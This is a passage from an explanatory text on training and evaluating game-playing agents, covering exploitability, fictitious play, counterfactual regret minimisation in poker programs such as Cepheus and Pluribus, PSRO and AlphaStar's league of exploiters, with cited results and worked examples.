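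Learning a best response takes a lot of computation. In Leduc poker, the six-card game described earlier, it takes 150 seconds, while calculating the best response exactly takes 30 microseconds. For chess and Go, the researchers trained each adversary for a day on 68 specialised chips. They recommend exact calculation wherever it is feasible.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) have since released code with *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that computes an exact best response in 11 to 47 seconds for five larger games, including versions of liar's dice and of noughts and crosses with hidden moves. A player in these games can face between 6 million and 27 million distinguishable situations, compared with 936 in Leduc poker. Rudolph and colleagues argue that low exploitability in Leduc poker is poor evidence that a method will do well in larger games.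 A learner meets Leduc's few situations repeatedly and can refine its policy for each, but in a large game it must handle situations it has never seen.

Many researchers still use small games for exact measurement and fixed opponents in other games. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of games for training and testing agents, reports exploitability for Leduc and an even simpler form of poker. For its six other games, it reports results against a fixed opponent trained by self-play. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an agent can score well in such tests by exploiting the peculiar flaws of one opponent while remaining vulnerable to other opponents.

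A learned adversary avoids that problem because it trains against the agent under test. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used this approach to test Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Learned adversaries won about 1 point per round from a version of Solly trained for only 10,000 steps, and less from versions trained for longer. These winnings are again a lower bound, so they could have fallen because Solly had fewer faults or because its faults had become harder to find.

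### How hard a fault is to find

Exploitability measures how much a player can lose, but not how easily an opponent could find the winning policy. *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength* (Davis, Burch and Bowling, 2014) compares two players that can both lose the maximum amount. One loses it whenever the opponent opens with a certain action, and the other loses it only to a single, complete policy. Their exploitability is equal, although an opponent would probably discover the opening action much sooner.

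Exploitability also predicts tournament results poorly. Davis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a pool of Leduc poker policies played each other. A policy's exploitability correlated at only 0.15 with its rank by total winnings, and at 0.30 with its rank in a contest that repeatedly eliminated the weakest player.

Davis and colleagues propose testing a player against adversaries ranging from a fixed policy to a full best response, because a single adversary of intermediate strength might beat two players by the same margin even though one is much harder to exploit, or might fail to exploit either. One way to build this range is to give a search algorithm different numbers of samples from the player's policy.

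Timbers and colleagues, who make the same objection with a chess example, measure how hard an exploit is to find by how long a learned adversary has to train before finding it. The adversary would beat a program that always resigns in its first game, but it might need a very long time to find the one sequence of moves that beats a strong program.

They tried this on programs they had trained with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns a board game by playing itself and then searches ahead before each move. In Go, their adversary eventually learned to beat the program no matter how long the program searched, but it needed significantly more training when the program searched longer. The amount of training needed therefore distinguished between versions of the program that all had a serious fault.

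In chess, the adversary learned to exploit a program trained on 50,000 batches of positions, but failed against versions trained on 100,000 or more. The later versions were probably stronger, but Timbers and colleagues also attribute the failure to a lack of signal. The adversary started from random play and never won, so its reward stayed flat. They suggest first training the adversary's network to predict the results of games the program plays against itself, so it starts with some knowledge of the game.

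## Training against the best response in poker

Developers can use a best response to measure how much their program can lose, and they can also train against it. The obvious training method, in which each player repeatedly switches to the best response to the other's last policy, fails even in rock-paper-scissors. If both players start with rock, both switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and the cycle repeats forever. Each policy in the cycle always plays the same move and has the maximum exploitability of 1.

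### Responding to the average of past play

In 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. (Berger (2005) points out that Brown's original procedure updated the players' beliefs in a different order from the modern version described here.)

*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact sequence of moves for rock-paper-scissors when both players start with rock and always settle ties the same way. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on. After 9 rounds, the average policy is 1/9 rock, 3/9 paper and 5/9 scissors. An opponent who always plays rock would win 5/9 − 3/9 = 2/9 per round against it, which is its exploitability. After 900 rounds, the players have chosen rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times,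 so exploitability is 20/900, or about 0.022. After 90,000 rounds it is about 0.0022.

In fictitious play, only the average policy improves. The players still cycle through the three moves, and the policy in any single round still has an exploitability of 1. But by round *n*, a new move shifts the average by only about 1/*n*, so the average moves in the shrinking steps that the rock-paper-scissors learner needed earlier.

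Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. In rock-paper-scissors, cutting exploitability tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds, and Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that no game would converge more slowly. Wang disproved this with a game of ten moves in which a tenfold cut takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that there is no limit to how slow fictitious play can get. For every whole number *k* of at least 2, they construct a game in which exploitability shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*^(1/*k*) after *t* rounds. With *k* = 4, each player has 20 moves, and cutting exploitability tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds. With *k* = 8, each player has 76 moves, and the same cut takes 100 million times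 as many. These games are built to be difficult, and fictitious play may not be this slow in poker, but they show that an exact best response in every round guarantees very little about how quickly a learner improves.

### Learning from regret

The method that came to dominate computer poker adjusts a policy more gradually. It uses regret, which is how much more a player would have earned from a different choice, with the opponent's choice held fixed. Under an update called regret matching, the player adds up the regret for each move over all past rounds, ignores any negative totals, and plays each move in proportion to what remains:

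probability of move *a* = max(*R*(*a*), 0) / sum of max(*R*(*b*), 0) over all moves *b*

Here *R*(*a*) is the total regret for not having played *a*. If no total is positive, the player chooses every move with equal probability.

The first two rounds of the example below come from *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013), and the third is added here. Each list gives the figures for rock, paper and scissors in that order.

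| Round | Learner's policy | Learner plays | Opponent plays | New regret | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 3 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | Paper | Rock | −1, 0, −2 | 0, 3, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | | | | |

In round 1, the learner loses a point with rock against paper. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so the regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In round 3 the learner wins, so the other two moves would have done worse and their total regrets fall. The learner then plays paper every time in round 4, a policy with an exploitability of 1. The average of its first three policies plays rock 3/18 of the time, paper 7/18 and scissors 8/18, and has an exploitability of only 2/9. Individual policies are erratic in this way throughout training, so the procedure returns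 the average.

### Why low regret means low exploitability

A player's average regret over *T* rounds is how much more it would have won per round with the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, state the theorem that if both players' average regrets are below ε in a two-player zero-sum game, their average policies form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than 2ε by changing policy alone.

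The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that player 1 has won *w* per round, so player 2 has won −*w*, and that their average regrets are *R*₁ and *R*₂. By the definition of regret, the best fixed policy for player 1 would have won *w* + *R*₁ against everything player 2 did. That is also what a best response wins against player 2's average policy. In the same way, a best response to player 1's average policy wins −*w* + *R*₂. When the two are added together, *w* cancels:

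exploitability of policy 1 + exploitability of policy 2 = *R*₁ + *R*₂

Neither exploitability can be negative, so neither can exceed the sum of the two regrets. The proof holds however the players chose their moves, as long as their regret is low.

### From one decision to a whole poker hand

A poker policy covers millions of decision points, so listing every complete policy to compute its regret is infeasible. In 2007, Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which keeps separate regret totals at each decision point. It weights the regrets by the probability that the deal and the opponent's policy would lead to that point if the player tried to reach it. They proved that a player's overall regret is no greater than the sum of the positive regrets at all its decision points, so CFR can limit overall regret by reducing the regret at each point separately.

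In the three-card game from the previous section, suppose the responder holds the queen and faces a bet from an opponent who bluffs with the jack half the time. Weighted by the reach probabilities, calling is worth −1/2 and folding −3/4. If the responder currently calls half the time, its policy is worth −5/8. Its regret for calling is −1/2 + 5/8 = 1/8 and its regret for folding is −1/8, so after a first round like this it would always call. Bluffing then becomes a mistake, so the opponent's regret for bluffing falls and the opponent bluffs less. Over many rounds the average bluffing rate approaches one third, where calling and folding are worth the same to a responder holding the queen.

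After *T* rounds of CFR, a player's average regret is at most

Δ × *N* × √*A* / √*T*

where Δ is the range of possible payoffs, *N* is the number of the player's decision points and *A* is the largest number of actions at any of them. Four times as many rounds halve the bound. In practice, Zinkevich and colleagues needed far fewer rounds than it suggests. They solved a simplified form of limit hold'em with 1.65 × 10¹² states in under 14 days on four processors, and the resulting policy's exploitability within that simplified game was 2.2 milliblinds per game.

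CFR is a form of self-play. The algorithm controls two players that improve against each other, so there is no separate adversary. *A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation* shows that CFR can also be thought of as a smoothed version of fictitious play.

### An opponent with the same blind spots

The figure of 2.2 applied only to opponents inside the simplified game. In real hold'em, a policy that CFR produced in an abstraction of the same size and design had an exploitability of 305. Its exploitability had been as low as 277 after about 45 minutes of training but rose as training continued. In another abstraction of similar size, exploitability fell to 241 before rising to 289.

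This is the overfitting that Johanson and colleagues found in 2011. Because an abstraction groups hands together, the learner and its training opponent must each play every hand in a group the same way. A real opponent can bet with only the better hands in a group, but the training opponent can't, so the learner loses nothing in training by leaving itself open to such bets. Early training removes mistakes that would lose money against anyone, but later training probably fits the policy ever more closely to an opponent limited by the same abstraction.

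An odd result from 2011 supports this explanation. Johanson and colleagues trained policies with deliberately wrong payoffs that gave the winner of each hand a bonus. A bonus of 4% lowered exploitability in the real game from 267 to 261. They suggested that the false payoffs might mask some of the abstraction's errors. At the least, the exact solution of the simplified game was not the best policy the simplified learner could play.

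### CFR-BR

The remedy was to let only the opponent play without an abstraction. The learner's equilibrium policy is then, by definition, the least exploitable one that its abstraction can represent. But storing a CFR opponent for the whole of limit hold'em would have taken 140 terabytes of memory.

Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, replaced that opponent with a best response and called the method CFR-BR. The learner updates its policy with CFR, and in every round the opponent plays a best response to the learner's current policy. A best-responding opponent has no positive regret, so the theorem above still applies. The learner does not cycle because regret matching responds to the opponents from all past rounds, not only the most recent one.

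Each training round needs a new best response, and computing each one exactly would take far too long. The researchers therefore used a hybrid opponent that learns by CFR in the early betting rounds, which are a tiny part of the game tree. In each training round, the procedure deals one set of public cards, computes a best response only for the part of the game that follows them, and then discards that response. This opponent needs about one gigabyte of memory. The theorem still holds with high probability.

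The table gives exploitability in real hold'em, in milliblinds per game. Within each row, the learner uses the same abstraction.

| Learner's abstraction | Opponent in the same abstraction (CFR) | Opponent in the full game (CFR-BR) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 groups of hands, 57 million decision points | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000 groups, 57 million decision points | 289 | 61 |
| Hyperborean 2011, 5.8 billion decision points | 104 | 41 |

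Trained against the better opponent, a learner with 57 million decision points became less exploitable than the 2011 champion-class program, which had a hundred times as many. Another policy, small enough to fit on a floppy disk, had an exploitability of 218, lower than that of most programs from the 2010 competition.

Results in a smaller game confirmed that restricting the opponent caused the problem. In a two-round version of hold'em, small enough to store an unrestricted CFR opponent, the learner's exploitability was 144 when trained against an opponent in its own abstraction and 81 when trained against the unrestricted one. CFR-BR also reached 81. The learner could represent the better policy in either case, but training against an opponent in its own abstraction did not find it.

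As in the 2010 competition, lower exploitability did not lead to better match results. The CFR-BR policies lost 17 to 26 milliblinds per game to CFR policies from the same abstraction. They also lost more to Hyperborean 2011 than the CFR policies did.

### Cepheus and the end of the abstraction

In 2015 the University of Alberta group announced Cepheus, which did without the abstraction. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned by self-play in the full game, where its opponent could make every distinction that a real one could. The group used the exact best response to measure progress, not to train.

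Cepheus used a variant called CFR+, which resets negative regret totals to zero so that the player returns to an action as soon as it proves useful. In ordinary CFR, an action with a total of −100 has to make up all 100 before the player tries it again. The computation ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days and reduced exploitability to 0.986 milliblinds per game. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved" because a person who played perfectly against Cepheus for 12 hours a day over 70 years could not be confident of finishing ahead.

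The researchers also tested older programs against Cepheus, an almost perfect player. The losses below have margins of error of 2 to 3 milliblinds.

| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR | 37 | 9.2 |

(The CFR-BR figure is lower than the 41 above. Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, notes that the training run continued after the 2012 paper.)

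Hyperborean 2009 was far more exploitable than its predecessor but lost slightly less to Cepheus. CFR-BR and Hyperborean 2011 did about equally well, although a best response could win nearly three times as much from one as from the other. As in Leduc poker, a near-equilibrium opponent won only a fraction of what a best response would have won.

### Programs for no-limit poker

No-limit hold'em is too large for this approach, and using a smaller abstraction of the game leaves the faults that local best response exposed. DeepStack uses CFR to recompute its policy at each decision against a simulated opponent that could hold any cards.

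Recalculating the policy can create new weaknesses, because the right play depends on how both players would have acted earlier. Moravčík and colleagues solve this by keeping two lists. One gives the probability that DeepStack holds each possible hand, given its actions so far. The other gives a limit on how much the opponent should be able to win with each hand it might hold. DeepStack looks for a policy that keeps the opponent within those limits, so that recalculating does not make DeepStack more exploitable overall.

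It looks only a few actions ahead, and a neural network estimates what each hand is worth beyond that point. The network learned from about 11 million random poker situations that the researchers had solved in advance. They prove that exploitability is less than

*k*₁ε + *k*₂/√*T*

where ε is the largest error in the network's estimates, *T* is the number of CFR rounds at each decision, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that depend on the game. To play at human speed, however, DeepStack considers only two or three bet sizes besides betting everything, and this voids the guarantee. The main evidence about its worst case is therefore the earlier result that local best response lost more than 350 milliblinds per game to it.

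Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm developed at the same time, began with self-play in an abstraction of the game and re-solved the later parts of each hand in finer detail during play. In January 2017 it won 147 milliblinds per hand from four leading professionals over 120,000 hands, though this result does not bound its exploitability. Between sessions, it computed responses to bets the professionals had made that its stored policy handled poorly. The professionals therefore served partly as an adversary, because their attempts to find weaknesses determined what the program learned next.

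ReBeL, which Noam Brown and colleagues at Facebook published in 2020, used search during self-play training as well as in play. Its network learned from positions that arose as the program played itself, with CFR choosing the actions of both sides. Local best response lost 881 milliblinds per hand to ReBeL, more than it lost to DeepStack. This doesn't show that ReBeL is less exploitable, because local best response gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

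### More than two players

The theorem linking regret to exploitability assumes that one player's winnings are the other's losses. Neller and Lanctot describe a game without this property, in which Monica and Gary each choose between a film and a football match. If both choose the film, Monica gets 2 and Gary gets 1, and these payoffs are swapped if both choose football. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

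Suppose they have gone to the film together half the time and to football together the other half. Each has averaged 1.5, and no fixed choice would have earned either more than 1, so neither has any positive regret. But each player's average policy is to choose at random. If they play those policies independently, they often end up apart and average only 0.75. Monica could raise her score to 1 by always choosing the film, so the average policies are not an equilibrium. Adding a third player who makes no choices and pays the other two their winnings would turn this into a three-player zero-sum game with the same problem.

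Even finding an equilibrium would not be enough, because a game can have several and the players may choose different ones. Monica and Gary are in equilibrium if both choose the film or both choose football, but they get nothing if Monica chooses the film and Gary chooses football. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can compute an equilibrium policy alone and rely on its guarantee, whichever equilibrium the opponent chooses. With more players, the result depends on what the others do, and two of them can change their play in ways that hurt a third.

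Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus plays against five opponents without a guarantee. It first trained in an abstraction against copies of itself, using a form of CFR. During play it searches ahead, assuming that each opponent may continue with the policy from training or with one of three variants that favour folding, calling or raising, so it doesn't rely on a single prediction of how the others will play. In 10,000 hands, each against five professionals, it won an average of 48 milliblinds per hand, with a standard error of 25. The evidence for its strength is this record against people, because nobody has a bound on how much five opponents who knew its policy could win from it.

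## Populations of opponents

Fictitious play and regret minimisation keep a learner from cycling through the same strategies by averaging over everything both sides have done. In games too large for this averaging, researchers often store earlier opponents as separate players, called a population, and train the learner against a mixture of them.

### Skill and cycles

A player can beat another because it is more skilled or because its style happens to suit that opponent. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this distinction. In a transitive game, every player has a rating, and the result between two players is the difference between their ratings. In a cyclic game, every player's wins against some opponents balance its losses to others, so no player is best. The paper proves that any two-player zero-sum game with the same rules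 for both sides is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

Suppose that A beats B by an average of 0.5 points a game, B beats C by 0.5, and C beats A by 0.2. Each player's rating is its average result against all three players, counting 0 against itself, so A's rating is (0.5 − 0.2)/3 = 0.1, B's is 0 and C's is −0.1. The rating differences account for only 0.1 of A's margin over B and 0.1 of B's margin over C, and they wrongly predict that A will beat C by 0.2. Subtracting the rating differences from the actual margins leaves a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.4.

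Training against one fixed opponent fails even when skill is all that matters. Under the Elo system used in chess, the chance of winning is a logistic function of the difference in ratings. A learner much stronger than its opponent therefore wins almost every game, which makes the reward flat, as described earlier. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that the gradient then vanishes.

Self-play solves that problem because the opponent improves along with the learner. But it assumes that a player who beats the latest version also beats the earlier ones. Suppose policy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A learner that starts with C and always switches to a policy that beats its current one will move to B, then to A, then back to C, earning a positive reward at every switch.

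### Double oracle

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced a way to build a population while planning routes for a robot. The robot has to cross a building in which an adversary has hidden sensors, and it is penalized for distance travelled and time in view. It can't detect the sensors, so it should choose at random among several good paths. In principle, the problem can be written as a large table with a row for every path, a column for every sensor placement and a penalty in each cell.

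Writing out the whole table is impractical, but finding the best path against known sensors is easy, because ordinary route-finding software can do it. A procedure that returns a best response is called an oracle. The double oracle method uses one for each side and starts with a single path and a single placement:

1. Solve the small game in which each side can use only the options on its list. The solution is a mixture of paths and a mixture of placements.
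2. Find the best of all possible paths against that mixture of placements, and the best of all possible placements against that mixture of paths.
3. Add both to the lists and repeat, stopping when neither is new.

The cost of the robot's best response is a lower bound on the robot's cost under optimal play, and the cost of the adversary's best response is an upper bound. When both responses are already on the lists, neither side can improve on its current mixture, so the bounds are equal and the mixtures form an equilibrium of the full game, even though most of the table was never filled in. The process must reach this point because the number of options is finite.

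On a map with 328 possible sensor placements, double oracle took 8.4 seconds, and solving the full problem directly took 104 seconds. Double oracle needed 47 rounds, so the adversary's list held at most 48 of the 328 placements. On a finer map with 92 placements, double oracle took 18 seconds and the direct calculation took 8,713 seconds, though McMahan and colleagues note that the computer was running short of memory during the direct calculation.

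### Policy-space response oracles

Route-finding software can't compute a best response in poker or a video game, so *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses reinforcement learning instead. Its method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a population of complete policies, usually neural networks. PSRO plays them against each other to estimate a table of average results, solves the game described by that table to get a mixture of policies, and trains a new policy against that mixture. In each training game, the new policy faces one frozen opponent drawn from the mixture.

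Here is the loop in rock-paper-scissors, with one population for both players and always-rock as its only member at the start.

| Round | Population | Solution of the game among its members | Exploitability | Best response to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | 1 | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Each 1/3 | 0 | None wins |

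Exploitability doesn't improve in round 2. The solution doesn't use rock, which loses to paper, but the cycle would continue if a developer deleted rock because it looked useless. The population in round 3 would then be paper and scissors, and the solution would be to always play scissors.

PSRO reaches the exact equilibrium after two additions, far sooner than fictitious play, but only by adding every move in the game. Lanctot and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as an example of this worst case, and cite evidence that equilibria in many larger games use a smaller share of the available strategies. This is not guaranteed in general, and in 2024 Zhang and Sandholm proved that the number of rounds double oracle needs can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

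Other training methods are special cases of PSRO that weight the population differently. Putting all the weight on the newest member gives the cycling process in which each player responds to the other's last policy. Equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues object that a learner trained only against an equilibrium never encounters situations that equilibrium players avoid, so they give every member of the population a minimum probability.

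Murphy explains that PSRO converges to an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game if both the solution and the best responses are exact. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) warns that the guarantees do not extend to other games. Exact best responses are also rarely available. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) notes that in large games, even measuring how far a population is from equilibrium requires learned best responses. A poorly trained best response can therefore make the population appear closer to equilibrium than it is.

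Lanctot and colleagues tested how much a policy depends on the opponent it trained with. They trained pairs of agents to play laser tag in separate runs, then swapped opponents between runs. The new pairs scored 34% less on the simplest map and 72% less on the most complex one, although every run had used the same procedure. A parallel version of PSRO that trained ten levels of policies reduced these drops to 5.5% and 15%.

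In Leduc poker, PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first than that of neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), a version of fictitious play that uses neural networks, but NFSP ended up less exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that NFSP learns a more accurate average at each decision, whereas PSRO picks one complete policy at the start of a game and follows it to the end. PSRO won more from weak fixed opponents than NFSP did.

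### The AlphaStar league

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of the map. Each player chooses one of three races, which have different units, and has around 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a program by the AI company DeepMind that was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, then trained within a population its developers called a league.

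The league held frozen copies of agents from throughout training, almost 900 by the end. Many were too weak to teach the learner anything, so choosing opponents uniformly at random would have wasted games. The league instead chose each opponent with a probability proportional to a function of *x*, the learner's win rate against that opponent. The usual function was (1 − *x*)^*p*, where a larger *p* concentrates training on the hardest opponents. For struggling agents, the function was *x*(1 − *x*), which favours opponents of similar strength. The table shows the chance of meeting each of four opponents, with *p* set to 2 for illustration.

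| Learner's win rate | Equal chances | (1 − *x*)² | *x*(1 − *x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 25% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 25% | 76% | 21% |

In the earlier one-parameter example, *x*(1 − *x*) is also the gradient of a pass-or-fail reward, so this rule favours the opponents that give the strongest training signal. The harder rule keeps the learner playing against a rare strategy that beats it until the learner can win, even though that strategy would hardly affect the learner's average result against 900 opponents.

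The league trained three kinds of agent:

- **Main agents** were the players that DeepMind wanted to improve, one for each race. They spent 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against past members of the whole league, chosen by the harder rule. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and older main agents that they could no longer beat.
- **Main exploiters**, also one for each race, trained to beat the current main agents. Once an exploiter won more than 70% of its games against all three, or ran out of time, the league stored a copy and reset the exploiter to the policy that imitated people. An exploiter that won less than 20% of its games could practise against earlier main agents, because constant defeat would have given it a flat reward.
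- **League exploiters**, two for each race, trained against the whole league to find strategies that no member could beat. The league stored copies of them too, and each time there was a 25% chance of a reset.

An exploiter could be a poor player overall and still beat the main agent with one unusual attack it wasn't prepared for, even if almost any prepared opponent would stop that attack.

### Which opponents helped

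Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of this design in smaller experiments with one map and one race. The first table compares main agents trained without exploiters. The last column gives each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. A low figure means the agent forgot how to beat strategies it had once mastered.

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
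|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced nearly all of the playing strength. Adding past opponents gained only 21 Elo points, but it prevented forgetting, a benefit that the Elo rating barely reflected.

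Adding the exploiters to the best training mixture above had a larger effect on strength, as the next table shows. Relative population performance measures how well one league does against another when each uses the equilibrium mixture of its own members, so a higher figure means the league is harder to exploit.

| League | Elo rating of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
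| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main exploiters added | 1,693 | 35% |
| League exploiters added as well | 1,824 | 62% |

Past versions of a main agent can reveal what it has forgotten, but they were never trained to find faults in the current version, as main exploiters were. League exploiters searched for strategies that the whole league, including the main exploiters, had missed. The experiment doesn't show how well league exploiters would work alone, because the researchers added them last. Each new role also added agents to training, so extra computation may explain part of the gains.

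Human data made a bigger difference than either kind of exploiter, and without it the rating was 149. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent skilled with ground units will do worse at first if it tries air units, and is very unlikely to stumble on the thousands of steps needed to use them well. An adversary that learns from scratch has the same difficulty. Starting each exploiter from human play gave it access to strategies that the league might never have discovered.

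The researchers also held back 17 strategies from the league, and the main agents beat more of them as training continued. The exploiters' performance declined over the same period, which suggests that faults in the main agents were becoming harder to find. The human games are weaker evidence of this because AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues say these matches do not directly measure how easily people who faced it repeatedly could exploit it.

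Exploiters need enough training to be useful. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to rebuild AlphaStar's league with less computing power. Each exploiter would have needed more than ten days to train for as many steps between resets as AlphaStar's exploiters did. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, which never reset, and they fell further behind as training went on.

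### How large a population has to be

The number of opponents a learner needs depends on how many styles at its skill level can beat one another. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that this number is largest at middling skill. They picture a game's strategies as an upright spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles among strategies of similar skill. The top is narrow at both ends because near-perfect players have few different ways to play and the very worst players lose to almost everyone. In between are many styles with different strengths and flaws.

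Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a wide class of games has this shape, and they find it in tests of nine games. Rock-paper-scissors is an exception, because its three moves beat each other in a cycle and none takes more skill than another.

A game might have three beginners who form a rock-paper-scissors cycle and three experts who form another, with every expert beating every beginner. A learner trained only against the "rock" beginner can win by becoming the "paper" beginner, which is no improvement. If it has to beat all three beginners, it must become an expert. A population forces progress when it covers a whole cycle at the learner's level, because no policy within that cycle can beat every member.

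The population must be large enough for the widest part of the spinning top, which is at intermediate skill. A population big enough for beginners may be too small for intermediate players, who will then cycle through strategies without improving. A learner that gets past this stage needs fewer opponents again.

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) looked for this shape in games between people on two chess websites. It sorted strategies into layers by solving for an equilibrium, removing the strategies in it, and solving again for the rest. The layers were widest in the middle, and none held many more than 50 strategies. Simulated training on this data converged when the starting population had at least 50 members. This agrees well with the theory, but the figure of 50 comes from human chess games and can't be carried over to other games.

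AlphaStar's league also had more cycles among its less rounded players. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, which accounts for some of the difference. If a quarter of the stored players were main agents, as among the agents in training, chance would produce a ratio of 63 to 1, but the actual ratio was about 15,000 to 1.

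A larger population helps only if its members differ in ways that affect results. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that adding a second copy of scissors to rock, paper and scissors, or a player that loses in some new way, leaves the population as useful as before. They propose training each new agent to build on its strengths and ignore its weaknesses, which produces a population of specialists. They tested this method in Colonel Blotto, where players divide limited forces between battlefields, and in a similar game. It outperformed training against the population's equilibrium, and both methods greatly outperformed self-play.

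You also can't tell from a population which strategies it lacks. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is the better move. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that any player who looks inferior may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet.

### Evidence that simpler methods do as well

Researchers developed these methods partly because they believed that ordinary self-play fails in games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues tested that belief on the five games for which they had written exact exploitability calculations. One was liar's dice, with two five-sided dice for each player. The other four were two versions each of noughts and crosses and three-by-three Hex, a connection game, all with the opponent's moves hidden. A player who tries an occupied cell chooses again in one version and loses the turn in the other.

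The researchers compared seven algorithms. NFSP represented fictitious play, PSRO represented double oracle, and ESCHER represented regret minimisation with neural networks. R-NaD, a more specialised policy-gradient method, had been used for the board game Stratego. The other three, PPO, PPG and MMD, are generic policy-gradient methods. They trained these three by self-play, without a population.

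For each algorithm in each game, the researchers tried 50 random combinations of settings, running each combination three times for 10 million steps per run. They then ran the best five combinations ten more times with new random seeds, so that a lucky first result would not count. The 7,000 runs took more than 345,000 hours of processor time in total.

None of the four specialised methods outperformed the generic ones on exploitability. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO did poorly in three games, but in the version of Hex where a player can choose again, it found an equilibrium in some runs. NFSP and R-NaD came close to the generic methods in a few cases. The table shows MMD's average score against three of the methods in direct matches, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

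| Game | Against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Hidden Hex, choose again | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Hidden Hex, lose the turn | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Hidden noughts and crosses, choose again | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Hidden noughts and crosses, lose the turn | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Rudolph and colleagues suggest that the generic methods succeed because they all raise the expected reward, limit the size of each update, and pull the policy towards randomness. The pull towards randomness is the important feature for cycles. In rock-paper-scissors, it counteracts the tendency to put all the probability on the current best response, so the policy can spiral in towards equal probabilities instead of circling them. The researchers think that earlier studies made this pull too weak and therefore underestimated these methods.

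ESCHER's poor results reflect the difficulty of combining regret minimisation with neural networks, rather than regret minimisation being unsuited to the games. Rudolph and colleagues also ran exact versions of the algorithms, which store every decision in a table. In the version of hidden Hex where a player can lose the turn, CFR+ had an exploitability of about 0.001 after 512 rounds, while fictitious play's was still 0.19.

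These results call for caution because four of the games are similar to each other, and the researchers tested only the original forms of NFSP and PSRO, which have dozens of later variants. They suspect that all the algorithms would have kept improving after 10 million steps, so the slower ones might have caught up. They also expected the generic methods to win, and acknowledge that readers should scrutinise their tuning for that reason. Every method got the same number of trials, but the search for the generic methods started from a randomness setting that had already worked for MMD in this kind of game.

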